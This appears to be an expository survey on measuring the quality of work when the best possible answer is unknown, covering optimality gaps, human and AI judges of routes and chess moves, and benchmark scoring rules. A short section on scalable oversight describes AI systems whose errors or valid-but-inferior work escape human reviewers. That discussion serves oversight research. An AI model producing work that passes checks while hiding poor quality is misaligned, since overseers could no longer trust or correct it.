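# Judging how good open-ended work is when the best possible answer is unknown

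## The quality gap and what is lost when the optimum is unknown

Judging a piece of work means saying how good it is compared with other work or with the best that anyone could do. For some tasks, the comparison with the best is exact. Suppose a delivery van must visit forty addresses and return to its depot, and the shortest route is 100 kilometres long. One planner submits a route of 103 kilometres and another submits one of 115. Both routes are usable and reach every address, but the first is 3% longer than the shortest route and the second is 15% longer. Anyone who knows the three lengths can calculate these gaps without examining the routes.

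Nobody has such a figure for an essay, a research plan or the design of a building. Teachers, editors, funding bodies and AI models judge such work anyway, using substitutes. They compare it with the best example on record, run tournaments, convene experts, or wait to see how things turn out. Each substitute recovers part of the information that the 100-kilometre figure gave directly.

### Work with nothing wrong in it

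The 115-kilometre route is a valid-but-inferior solution: it meets every stated requirement and has no identifiable error, but it is worse than other available work. An inspector with a checklist could trace each street, confirm each address and find nothing to correct, because the waste lies in the order of the stops as a whole. The waste shows only when the route is compared with a shorter one. By accepting the route, the company loses the better one it could have had.

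A scheme that scores work by counting errors cannot distinguish between two pieces with no marked errors, even if one is much better. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) examines one such scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, which is standard for judging non-literary translation. An annotator marks the faulty stretches of a translation and deducts points for each: 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one, and 25 for text that is no translation at all. The score is the total deduction, as a negative number, divided by the number of sentences, so the highest possible score is zero. Students who applied the scheme to literary passages rated nearly 60% of the published human translations as no better than machine output. When the same students picked the best and worst of four or five versions, they identified the human one 80 to 100% of the time.

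That contrast slightly overstates the advantage of direct comparison. The students did just as badly when they gave each translation an overall mark from 0 to 6, but professional translators using the same scale preferred the human version 94.4% of the time, so expertise mattered as well as method. The test also depends on the published human translation being better.

Counting faults can help identify inferior work, which is often faulty too, but it can't rank pieces of work that have no faults. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compares weaker and stronger research papers by the number of comments that an automated reviewer makes on each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

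### The optimality gap

For a task in which less is better, write f(x) for the cost of a solution x and f* for the lowest cost that any solution can have. The optimality gap is then

gap(x) = (f(x) − f*) / f*

The shortest route has a gap of 0, and the two planners' routes have gaps of 0.03 and 0.15. When higher values are better, the numerator becomes f* − f(x). The formula needs a positive f*. A solution's gap also depends on what the scoring rule counts. If the company pays one euro a kilometre plus a fixed 100 euros for the van, the same two routes cost only 1.5% and 7.5% more than the cheapest.

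Pass-or-fail marking does not separate validity from quality, whereas the quality gap does. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro puzzles in which it had to take labelled blocks out of towers and stack them in a stated order. The minimum number of moves can be calculated as two for every block that covers a wanted one, plus two to place each wanted block except the lowest. In a variant with two wanted blocks in every tower, the model found a valid plan for about 58% of the puzzles but a shortest plan for only 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than the optimum. About five in six of its valid plans were therefore longer than necessary, which a success rate alone would not show.

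### The discrimination curve

The gap describes the work. To describe the evaluator (a person, an AI model, or a person assisted by a model), an experimenter can show it many pairs of valid solutions to the same problem, ask which of the two is better, and sort the pairs by how far apart their gaps lie. The share of correct answers at each distance, plotted against the distance, is the discrimination curve:

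D(δ) = share of pairs ordered correctly, among pairs with |gap(x) − gap(y)| = δ

A useful evaluator's accuracy starts near 50%, where the solutions barely differ, and rises as the quality gap widens, while a guesser's stays at 50%. How soon accuracy rises and how high it gets are separate merits, so an evaluator might tell the 103-kilometre route from the 115-kilometre one nine times in ten and still do no better than chance when the routes are 103 and 104 kilometres.

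A single accuracy figure loses this, because it depends on the mix of easy and hard pairs the experimenter chose. Very different evaluators can also have the same accuracy. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. The rankings computed from their verdicts got much worse as the disagreements shifted towards pairs that were far apart. Brocai and Becker also tested real models on excerpts from school texts, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict both times on 66% of the closest pairs and 96% of the most distant. A consistent verdict can still be wrong, but we would expect this pattern if accuracy rises with the distance between the texts.

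On less tidy material, measured accuracy does not rise very high as the quality gap widens. Wijaya, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings*, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 which of two molecules had the higher value of a property already measured in the laboratory, such as solubility. The model performed near chance on similar molecules and reached only about 65% accuracy on the most dissimilar ones. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) reports an accuracy of 55.1% for pairs that differ by one point of quality, 63.5% for two points, 64.4% for three and 56.2% for four. The drop at four points may well be chance, because that group holds only 53 pairs, which leaves an uncertainty of about 13 percentage points in either direction.

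Neither of these curves required a known optimum. Wijaya and colleagues didn't know the best possible molecule, so they expressed each difference in standard deviations of the property within its dataset. A discrimination curve requires a trustworthy measure of how far apart two pieces of work are. Knowing f* adds a common unit. Two standard deviations may be a large difference within one collection of molecules but a small one compared with what is chemically possible, whereas a difference equal to 12% of the shortest route is the same proportion of waste on any map.

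### Order, size and headroom

In the delivery example, knowing that the shortest route was 100 kilometres established three things. The first was the order of the two routes, with 103 kilometres ahead of 115. The second was the size of the difference between them, 12 kilometres or 12% of the shortest route. The third was the headroom, the distance between the best work in hand and the best possible work, which was 3 kilometres. When the optimum is known, these three facts come together and are easy to mistake for one.

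An evaluator who has to choose between two answers will pick one however small the difference, so the choice doesn't show how much better the winner is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, that scored pairs of answers on a ten-point scale and also chose between them. The average difference in score was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, and neither model scored one set of answers higher than the other by a statistically significant amount. Both models still picked winners, and on many questions where the scores were almost equal, the winner changed when they judged again.

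Order is still the easier of the two to obtain. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), when AI judges score answers one at a time against a rubric, their reliability has a limit that adding test questions cannot raise. The paper measured this limit at between 0.600 and 0.798. For judges that compared two answers directly, even the lower ends of the estimates, 0.934 and 0.824, were above that range. This part of the study covered only 12 systems and 24 questions, but the difference between the methods is larger than the uncertainty.

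We can know which of two solutions is better, and by how much, without knowing how much headroom for improvement remains. The computation log in the University of Waterloo's *IDA8197* concerns a routing problem with 8,197 cities. In June 2002 a program found a tour of length 22,339, and in February 2003 Hung Dinh Nguyen found one of length 22,338, an improvement of exactly one unit. Nobody could prove whether a shorter tour existed until April 2017, when a new computation established that 22,338 was the optimum. Nguyen's tour had left no headroom for those fourteen years, but he could not have learned this from the tour or its length.

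### Three classes of task

Known-optimum tasks, for which people can compute both a solution's score and the best possible score, have all three. Such tasks can be large. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* presents a round trip of 178 days and a proof that no shorter one exists, given the walking times used. A tour 3% longer would still reach every bar but add more than five days. Researchers can test evaluators most cleanly on these tasks, by giving them pairs of routes with known gaps.

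Even here, the optimum is only as good as the score that defines it. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory that cuts rolls of packaging film and wants to fill next week's orders with the least waste. Each shift can process up to 500 metres, but the inspection team can check only 200, a limit the manager mentions as an afterthought. A planner who misses it can compute a provably optimal plan that schedules more film than the team can check.

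Other tasks, which may be called score-only tasks, have a computable score but no known optimum. They include packing problems and heuristic programming, where a contestant writes a program that must quickly find good solutions to problems too large to solve exactly. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai et al., 2025) collects 156 problems of this type. One asks for a set of irregular block shapes to be packed without overlap into the smallest possible grid, and the score is the share of the grid that the shapes fill. A human expert's packing filled 87%, and one by OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) filled 47%. Both packings were valid. The expert's was better by 40 percentage points, but its own headroom is unknown. No packing can fill more than 100% of its grid, so the expert's could improve by at most 13 points, but the shapes may not fit together that neatly, and the true figure could be ten points or none. The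 optimality gap is a fraction of f*, so it cannot be computed here, and one can say only how far one solution falls short of another.

Open-ended tasks, such as writing an essay or a research plan, have no computable score or optimum, so we can't compute the order of two answers, the size of the difference between them, or the headroom above them. Ranking two essays depends on someone's judgment, which is what we wanted to test. It is also unclear whether f exists, because readers who rank the same essays differently may be misjudging the same quality or accurately judging different ones.

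Some tasks are easy to judge even without a score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, to fuzzy, where no clear criterion exists and reasonable experts may differ. Deciding whether a photograph shows a bus is fuzzy in this sense, but anyone can do it. The tasks that are hard to judge are what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

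### When the work exceeds the supervisor

Much of the current interest in these questions comes from research on scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as the design of procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. A supervisor who could have written a better research plan herself can compare the plan she is given with her own. Otherwise, she has only the given plan to go on. She can look for errors, but if she finds none, she has learned that the plan is valid and very little about whether it is good.

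Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are chiefly concerned with undetected errors. They argue that training an AI system on human approval concentrates its remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and that more capable systems will produce more complex work that is harder to check. Valid but inferior work is a related, less noticeable problem. They count deciding whether a line of research is worth pursuing among the tasks that are hard to supervise, and a system given that task could deliver a long run of sound experiments on a poor question. Feedback that rewards only the absence of errors would give it no reason to choose a better question, just as a checklist of addresses gives a planner no reason to shorten a route from 115 kilometres to 103.

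### What the substitutes claim to supply

When the optimum is unknown, evaluators and those who test them have used five substitutes for it, some of which are easy to over-interpret. *OpenDeepThink* (2026), for example, uses 500 pairs of programs in which one had passed a set of hidden tests and the other had failed, so the better program was known in advance. An AI model that compared the two programs directly picked the better one 86.2% of the time; when it assessed each program alone, it judged both correctly in only 59.2% of pairs. Because each pair contains a right answer and a wrong one, success on this test does not establish that the model would notice when one valid program was worse than another. The table sets out what each substitute shows when interpreted strictly.

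| Substitute | Order | Size | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-known solution: the best that anyone has recorded | Above or below the record | Distance from the record | A minimum only, since someone may yet beat the record |
| Tournament ranking: an ordering computed from many pairwise judgments | Yes, among the candidates entered | In chances of winning | No |
| Expert panel | Yes, in the panel's opinion | If the panel gives marks | No |
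| Held-out outcome: a later result hidden from the evaluator | Yes, on that outcome | In the units of the outcome | No |
| Pairs whose better member is known in advance | Yes, within each pair | Only if the maker of the pair controlled the difference | No |

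## What evaluators do on tasks with a known optimum

Psychologists have tested whether people can tell a shorter route from a longer one without measuring. They use the travelling-salesperson problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest route that visits every dot on a page and returns to the start. There are fewer comparable tests of AI models, and most use chess.

### Rating how a tour looks

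Ormerod and Chronicle (1999), in *Global perceptual processing in problem solving*, showed people tours of ten dots and asked them to rate how good each one looked as a geometrical figure, from 1 (good) to 5 (poor). Each of the six dot layouts had five tours: the shortest possible and four that were 11–18%, 21–28%, 32–37% and 41–47% longer. Ratings worsened steadily as the tours got longer, although people were rating a shape and not estimating a distance.

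The raters may have been responding to something other than length. Vickers, Lee and colleagues (2006) point out in *The aesthetic appeal of minimal structures* that the layouts were unusually regular and differed in symmetry, and that the longer tours may have had more lines that crossed. Someone who disliked crossings and had no sense of length could have given similar ratings.

Vickers and colleagues therefore separated length from appearance. They generated random layouts of 25 dots and prepared 162 tours, none with crossings or obvious backtracking. The tours were 0–5%, 10–15% or 20–25% longer than a benchmark, a range typical of the tours people draw for themselves. Independently of length, they varied how many dots lay inside the layout's outer boundary and how many dots each tour joined to their nearest neighbours. Participants rated each tour's aesthetic appeal from 0 to 5.

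The gap predicted ratings far better than the other two features did. A formula using the gap and the number of interior dots predicted the average ratings of the 27 combinations with a correlation of 0.94, and the gap alone did nearly as well. Formulas without the gap fitted no better than assuming that every combination had the same rating. The search method used for the benchmark does not guarantee the shortest solution, but with only 25 dots any error is probably small.

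These results are averages over many people, and an average can be reliable even when individual judgments are not. If 25 people each have a 60% chance of picking the better of two tours, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. Individuals also differ in what they find attractive. In an earlier experiment that Vickers and colleagues describe, one group tried to draw the most attractive path through a set of dots and another tried to draw the shortest. Many of the paths were similar and some were identical, but a few people in the first group drew symmetrical figures, including spirals, that were much longer than necessary.

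### Choosing the shortest of four tours

In *Perceived optimality of competing solutions to the Euclidean travelling salesperson problem* (Kyritsis, Gulliver and colleagues, 2022), 120 volunteers each saw 50 layouts of 30 to 70 dots, with four tours of each layout side by side, and clicked on the tour that looked shortest. Four simple computer methods had produced the tours; one, for example, always goes to the nearest unvisited dot. The right answer was the shortest of the four, which was not necessarily the shortest possible, so the experiment tested whether people could compare tours, not whether they could judge how much shorter a tour could be.

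People picked the shortest of four tours 47% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. If the chance of picking a tour is proportional to a fixed strength, and the three longer tours are equally strong, this corresponds to being right about 73% of the time when choosing between the shortest tour and one longer tour. The number of dots had at most a small effect on accuracy.

MacGregor (2017), whom Kyritsis and colleagues cite, had reported higher success rates of 66% for judgments based on crossings and 91% for judgments based on the area a tour encloses. Kyritsis and colleagues suggest that online experiments are noisy and that all four of their tours may have looked mediocre. If the tours were often close in length, the 47% may reflect small gaps more than poor judgment. That figure pools every trial, so it can't separate the two explanations. The researchers have published their data,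 so anyone could measure the gaps and plot the discrimination curve.

### What people look at in place of length

Nobody can add up fifty line lengths by eye in a few seconds, so people must rely on cues that are easier to see, such as crossings. On a flat map, replacing two crossing legs with two that do not cross always shortens the tour, so a tour with a crossing is never optimal. But it may still be shorter than another tour without crossings, so the cue can mislead. In a small follow-up, Kyritsis and colleagues showed ten people two tours that differed only in whether the crossings lay inside or outside the figure. All ten judged the tour with internal crossings worse, and they described such tours as "messy" and "looping".

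People also use enclosed area as a cue, favouring tours that form a large, open loop over tours that fold in on themselves. Kyritsis and colleagues rank area as the strongest influence on people's choices, but their own figures make this ranking uncertain. Area alone explained 4% of the variation in what people selected, and adding the number of crossings raised this to 13%. MacGregor had found crossings more important than area.

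Once the analysis included area and crossings, adding the tour's true length raised the explained variation only from 13% to 14%, so length itself helped little more in predicting which tour people would choose. People may still have been sensitive to length, because area and crossings are correlated with it. Differences between participants accounted for a further 6%, and about four-fifths of the variation remained unexplained.

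The drawings contained more information than people used. Kyritsis and colleagues fitted a formula that used area, crossings and the evenness of the leg lengths to predict whether a tour was the shortest in its group of four. When the formula classed a tour as the shortest, it was right 96% of the time, and it identified 91% of the shortest tours in the test set. Evenness improved the formula's predictions but had no clear influence on people's judgments. The 96% is not directly comparable with people's 47%, because the formula classed each tour separately as shortest or not, and nearly half of the tours in its test set were the shortest in their group.

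### Chess as a near-known optimum

Researchers who test AI models often choose chess because a program can supply a reference score for any position. Stockfish, a free chess engine that plays much better than any human, searches through possible continuations and reports its evaluation in centipawns. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, define these as hundredths of a pawn, so that +100 is an advantage equivalent to one extra pawn for White. The loss from a move m is

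loss(m) = V(m*) − V(m)

where V is the engine's evaluation after the move, seen from the side of the player who makes it, and m* is the move with the highest evaluation. This resembles the optimality gap, with an estimate in place of the optimum.

The engine can't follow most games to their end, so it searches to a certain depth, measured in half-moves, and estimates which side is better at that point. A deeper search can change the evaluation and even the choice of best move, and studies use different search depths. *LLM CHESS* (2025) uses a depth of 20 and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) a depth of 12.

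The meaning of a centipawn is also uncertain. With perfect play from both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so two moves that both preserve a win are equally good in principle, even if the engine scores them a full pawn apart. *LLM CHESS* classifies bad moves by winning chances instead. A move is a blunder if it lowers the player's chances by 30 percentage points, a mistake at 20 and an inaccuracy at 10. Winning chances are easier to interpret than centipawns, but they are still estimates.

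One can verify a forced checkmate by checking every possible reply. Computers have also solved all endgames with seven or fewer pieces. Yet Wen and colleagues left forced checkmates out of their evaluation questions, and *Beyond Accuracy* excludes them from a set of positions with only one legal move, so these tests omit the positions where the engine's evaluation is closest to a proof.

When measuring a discrimination curve, an experimenter can rely on the engine's ranking of two moves if they are far apart in quality. If the moves are nearly equal, an evaluator who disagrees with the engine may be right. The experimenter could reduce this problem by keeping only pairs whose order stays the same when the engine searches deeper.

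On smaller optimisation problems, the same calculation can be exact. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar, 2026) trains models on tasks such as routing. When the task is small enough, a solver finds the best possible completion of a partial solution. The exact loss from a step is the amount by which it lowers the value of the best completion.

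### AI models as judges

Few published tests have an AI model choose the better of two valid solutions when the difference in quality is known. For routing, *Visual Reasoning and Multi-Agent Approach in Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs)* (2024) comes close. OpenAI's GPT-4o selects the best of several routes from drawings, without distances or coordinates. But the choice is one step in a system for finding routes, and the instructions include the rule that fewer crossings generally mean a shorter distance. Success would show how well that rule works, and the model might not be able to judge length any other way.

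In a more direct test, using chess, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) asked eight commercial models which of two reasonable moves was better (*Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed*). The positions came from the online server Lichess, and the two moves' engine scores always differed by more than a set threshold. Over 1,000 positions, the models were right between 46% and 56% of the time, and only OpenAI's o1-preview, at 56.4%, was clearly above chance. The threshold had removed the close calls, so a capable evaluator should have found these pairs easy. All eight models date from 2023 or 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so these scores don't show how well a current model would do.

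Accuracy rose when each move came with notes by chess experts. Strategic notes gave the aim of a move, such as taking space in the centre, and raised o1-preview's accuracy to 65.4%. Tactical notes listed the likely next moves, described the resulting position, and raised accuracy to 77.2%. The positions differed between conditions, but this probably doesn't explain the improvement, because GPT-4o scored 46–47% on every set when Wang and colleagues removed the notes.

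Stockfish had generated the move sequences in the tactical notes, which gave the models part of the calculation, so this was not a test of unaided judgment. In one position, a queen move led to checkmate on the next turn, and the note ended with "Checkmate!". GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the move, but o1-preview still rejected it because a pawn stood on the square the queen needed, even though the queen could capture the pawn.

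Models also had trouble judging the size of an advantage. Wen and colleagues showed 15 models 500 positions and asked them to pick the engine's evaluation from five options, spaced two pawns apart. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5 with extended reasoning, was right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It judged the positions this poorly even though it scored 97% on questions about the rules and the state of the board.

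In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two versions of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash recognized failed work more reliably than work that was merely inferior. The models read descriptions of simulated spacecraft landings and judged which had gone better. The descriptions included physical measurements, engine use and the outcome, but not the simulator's score. When one craft had crashed and the other had not, the models ranked them essentially perfectly. When one had come to rest and the other had reached the time limit, they agreed with the score only 62–66% of the time. The test used a known score, not a known optimum. The models also didn't know how the simulator awarded points, so some of the disagreement may reflect a different but reasonable view of what makes a good landing.

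### Why solving is a poor guide to judging

AI models have become very good at solving optimisation problems, but far fewer studies test how well they judge solutions than how well they produce them. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), models write programs that maximise revenue under a model of customers' choices. On one family of problems, the programs by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4 reached the benchmark optimum in all 628 cases. Such a model could presumably also write code to score any two solutions, which would make it an excellent evaluator of these problems. It might still be unable to recognise the better solution by reading the two, which is how it would have to judge an essay or a research plan.

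Studies of people suggest that someone can be good at producing solutions without being good at judging them. People draw travelling salesman tours that are close to optimal, and sometimes beat common computer methods, but Kyritsis and colleagues' volunteers picked the shortest of four tours less than half the time. People also seem to rely on different features when drawing and judging. The tours they draw tend to have few indentations, but in an earlier study by MacGregor (2012) they did not use indentations to compare tours.

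*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes judging which of two given chess moves is better as considerably less challenging than playing a game. None of the 13 models tested in the paper beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at the level of a human amateur. A model could lose every game to Maia-1100 and still do well on pairs of moves, so we can't convert a solving score into a judging score, or the reverse.

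Solver studies can still provide test cases for evaluators. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) had a model plan routes between two rooms on a small grid. With their method, the model's plans reached the goal in 89% of problems but were as short as possible in only 77%. In the other 12%, the plan worked but took a known number of extra steps, and an experimenter could pair it with a shortest plan.

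However, every step in such a plan counts equally, so an evaluator can compare plans by counting steps. The same is true of the block-stacking plans of Bohnet and colleagues. It would be better to show an evaluator one of these plans at a time and ask whether a shorter one exists, which tests whether it can recognize room for improvement. Comparisons between two solutions would work better on problems where the evaluator can't read off each solution's score, such as routes drawn without distances. The tasks of Astorga and colleagues would suit this, since one program checks whether a solution is valid and another computes its score, which an experimenter can withhold.

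### Findings to test on other tasks

None of these experiments provides a full discrimination curve. The tour ratings are averages within three broad bands, the choices among four tours pool all the gaps, and the chess pairs all lie above a single threshold. But they do suggest six narrower findings that researchers could test on other kinds of work:

1. A group's average rating falls as the quality gap widens, even when the work has no visible faults. On tours, the averages separated work within 5% of the benchmark from work that was 10–15% worse. A test needs at least three levels of quality that someone has established independently of the raters.

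2. A single person choosing among four valid pieces of work picks the best about half the time. A test should report the gaps between the four.

3. An AI evaluator is almost always right when one piece of work has failed outright, and at least 30 percentage points less accurate when neither has. A test should give the same evaluator both kinds of pair and tell it what counts as good.

4. Surface features predict people's choices, and true quality adds little to the prediction. On tours, it added one percentage point of explained variation. A test should measure the surface features first and then see how much the known quality adds.

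5. Notes on the concrete consequences of an option improve an AI evaluator's accuracy more than notes on its aims. For o1-preview the gains were 21 and 9 percentage points. The notes in a new test should come from someone who doesn't know which option is better.

6. People who produce better work are not reliably better at judging it. The tour studies measured drawing and judging in different groups, so a proper test would have the same people do both.

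## Best-known solutions, bounds and reference works as stand-ins for the optimum

Some tasks can be scored but have no known optimum, so researchers usually compare solutions with the best one on record, called the best-known solution. If the work has no computable score, as with a research proposal, they compare it with a published paper or an expert's work.

### Scoring against a record

Write f_b for the cost of the best-known solution. The reported gap uses it in place of the true optimum f*:

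reported gap(x) = (f(x) − f_b) / f_b

Suppose the true optimum is 100, the best-known solution costs 110 and a candidate costs 121. The reported gap is 10%, but the true gap is 21%. The record is itself 10% above the optimum, and the two excesses multiply:

1 + true gap = (1 + reported gap) × (1 + the record's own gap)

The reported gap can't be larger than the true gap, and the record always has a reported gap of zero. How much the reported gap understates the true gap depends on how strong the record is, which depends on how hard people have tried to beat it.

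A weak record doesn't change the ranking of candidates on a single problem, because all their values are divided by the same number, but it can change the ranking of their averages over several problems. Suppose two minimization problems both have an optimum of 100, and their records are 110 and 100. Solver A's solutions have values of 132 and 100, and solver B's have values of 110 and 121. Measured from the optimum, B is slightly better, with an average gap of 15.5% against A's 16%. Measured from the records, A looks better, with an average gap of 10% against B's 10.5%, because the weak record lowers A's gap on the first problem by 12 percentage points and B's by only 10.

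Old scores get worse whenever someone improves the record. If the record falls from 110 to 105, the gap for the candidate at 121 grows from 10% to about 15%, even though the candidate hasn't changed. Gaps from papers that used different records are therefore not comparable. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing the raw objective values, so that anyone can recompute the gaps.

### How four benchmarks set the reference

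In *CO-Bench*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025) had AI models write programs for 36 types of optimisation problem, mostly from OR-Library, an archive researchers have built up over more than 30 years. The score is the ratio between the value of a program's solution and the optimal or best-known value, so 1 means a tie. Unless the value it ties with is known to be optimal, a better solution may still exist.

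Invalid solutions score 0, which makes the averages hard to interpret. The highest average, 0.84, came from OpenAI's o3-mini using a search method called FunSearch. Its programs were valid on every test case for only half of the problems, so some of the 16% shortfall comes from invalid solutions rather than from valid ones that fell short of the reference. Sun and colleagues also report the share of test cases on which a program scores above 99% of the reference. This share depends on how good the reference is, since a cost of 111 passes if the record is 110 but fails if it is 105.

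AI-written programs beat the best-known solution on three of the 36 problems. The published formula penalizes such improvements because it always divides the smaller value by the larger, so a score can't exceed 1. If the best-known solution costs 110 and a program finds one that costs 105, the program scores 0.95, less than the 1 it would get for matching the record. Dividing the record by the new cost, without a cap, would give 1.05. But when uncapped scores are averaged, those above 1 can offset poor results on other problems.

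Some AI systems are designed to improve on best-known solutions. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a language model to rewrite programs, runs each version and keeps the promising ones. Ha, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SPECEVO*, credit it with mathematical discoveries and test their own system on seven of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. When an AI system beats a human record, later systems are compared with that system's result instead of the best human work.

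Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, subtract the record instead of dividing by it. If V(s) is the score of solution s, with higher values better, the performance gain is

G(s) = V(s) − V_known

where V_known is the best score among the solutions already known. If someone averages two solvers' gains over the same tasks, the records cancel out of the comparison, so a weak record can't reverse the order. The drawback is that tasks with large units dominate the average unless someone rescales them.

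In some competitions, an entrant's score depends on who else took part. Zhang and colleagues converted these relative scores to absolute ones and checked that the new scores largely preserved the original rankings. They kept 18 of 197 candidate tasks and describe all 18 as having clear room for improvement, but nobody can be sure of that without a known optimum. For fourteen years, Nguyen's tour of 8,197 cities would have seemed to have room for improvement, although it was already optimal.

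Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPT-BENCH*, measure how far a model gets from a starting solution towards an expert's:

share closed = (M_current − M_initial) / (M_expert − M_initial)

M is the task's own measure, such as accuracy. For 20 machine-learning tasks from the competition site Kaggle, the expert figure comes from a gold-medal solution. The best model, o3-mini, closed an average of 0.65 of the distance to that figure in 20 rounds of revision. The gold-medal solution shows only what strong competitors achieved, so a model could do better and score above 1, although Li and colleagues call the solution an upper bound.

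The starting solution affects the score as much as the expert's solution does. If the starting program is 70% accurate, the expert's 80% and the model's 76.5%, the model scores 0.65, the fraction of the gap between the starting program and the expert's that it has closed. If the starting program were 60% accurate, the same model would score 0.83. If the starting program were still 70% accurate but the expert's were 85%, the model would score 0.43.

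OPT-BENCH also includes ten problems that no known fast method always solves optimally. For these, the reference solution comes from a heuristic such as simulated annealing, which improves a solution through random changes. Li and colleagues chose heuristics to represent expert human reasoning, as distinct from the optima that industrial solvers find. A model could therefore score 1 and still fall short of the optimum by an amount that a solver could have measured.

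FrontierCS, the collection of 156 problems that includes the block-packing task, usually gives 0 for a trivial solution and 100 for matching an expert's. Most of its scoring formulas stop at 100, so a solution that beats the expert's scores the same as one that matches it. The choice of trivial solution can also make the scores look generous. In one problem, a program draws a map on a square grid so that specified countries touch, and a smaller grid is better. For a map of five countries, the expert's grid was 7 cells wide and the grid from OpenAI's GPT-5 was 15. GPT-5's grid would still earn about two-thirds of the points, because the scale starts at a width of 30.

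The experts averaged 95 points on the algorithmic problems. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the models that Mang and colleagues tested in late 2025, averaged 29. Part of this gap comes from how Mang and colleagues chose the problems. Reviewers checked that the human solution was significantly stronger than the best model's, so problems on which a model had already caught up were unlikely to be included. The 66-point gap therefore probably overstates the experts' lead on similar problems in general.

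Mang and colleagues plan to refine the reference solutions and scoring thresholds when models approach or overtake the experts. This would again leave room for scores to improve, but old and new scores would not be comparable unless someone rescored the old programs.

The table applies each rule to the earlier example, with a true optimum of 100 and a starting solution that costs 150. For InnoGym's rule, performance is the negative of the cost.

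| Scoring rule | Candidate at 121, record at 110 | Same candidate, record at 105 | New solution at 105, scored against 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | 21% | 21% | 5% |
| Reported gap | 10% | 15% | −5% |
| Ratio to the record (CO-Bench) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.95 as published, 1.05 uncapped |
| Gain over the record (InnoGym) | −11 | −16 | +5 |
| Share of the distance closed (OPT-BENCH) | 0.73 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
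| The same share out of 100, capped (FrontierCS) | 73 | 64 | 100 |

### Proving that no solution can be better

In a minimization problem, the best-known solution gives an upper bound on the optimum, because the lowest possible value can't be higher than one already achieved. A lower bound requires a proof that no solution can have a value below it. It usually comes from a relaxation, a version of the problem with some of the rules dropped. The relaxed problem still allows every valid solution, so its minimum can't be higher than the original problem's.

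In the delivery problem, removing one leg from a round trip leaves a set of roads that still connects every address. So no round trip can be shorter than the shortest set of roads that connects them all, which a computer can find quickly. Relaxations that keep more of the rules give higher bounds but take longer to solve.

If a relaxation shows that no solution can have an objective value below 95, and the record is 110, the optimum lies between them. The record's gap is therefore at most 16%, and the gap of the candidate at 121 is between 10% and 27%. If the bound equals the record, the record is optimal and the headroom is zero.

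This reasoning works only if the relaxed problem allows every valid solution to the original. If someone adds an extra rule by mistake, the bound may exclude the true optimum. The computer must also solve the relaxed problem exactly, or at least find a value that its optimum can't fall below.

Even a correct bound may be far from the optimum. One FrontierCS problem asks for the smallest square container that holds n squares with sides of length 1. The squares have a total area of n, so the container's side must be at least √n. This bound leaves out the requirement that the squares keep their shape. For ten squares, it is 3.162, about 15% below the best human packing's side of 3.707. Mang and colleagues describe that packing as minimal, so it can't be improved. Their scoring rule gives it 95 points, and the last five would require a container smaller than any that can exist.

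Relaxation also needs a mathematical description of the score and of every valid solution. A researcher who wants to know how accurate a program could be on hidden data has no such description. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the best achievable accuracy may be well below that if some of the data are mislabeled.

### Estimating the optimum from repeated runs

Many search programs start from random points and finish with a different solution each time. If hundreds of runs that minimize the same quantity stop just above the same value, there may be few or no solutions below it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in samples, provides a way to estimate the optimum from these results.

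The method relies on the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, which concerns the best value in a large sample of independent draws from the same distribution. As the sample grows, the best value, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three families of distribution. One of these, the Weibull, has a finite endpoint, which suits a problem whose cost can't fall below some minimum. For costs it takes the form

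P(a run ends above c) = exp(−((c − a) / b)^k), for c ≥ a

where b sets the spread and k the shape. The endpoint a is the estimate of the optimum. A researcher treats the result of each run as the best of many draws and finds the values of a, b and k that fit the results.

*A thrust to trust minimum thrust* (2025) applies this method to the largest possible value of a quantity in physics. On larger versions of the problem, different runs of the search programs ended at different values, and the highest might not have been the true maximum. The researchers fitted a Weibull distribution to estimate the maximum. In some cases, the estimate did not differ from the highest value they had found.

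The estimate can depend heavily on the shape of the distribution. If n runs follow the formula above, the expected values of the best and the average result satisfy

(best − a) / (average − a) = n^(−1/k)

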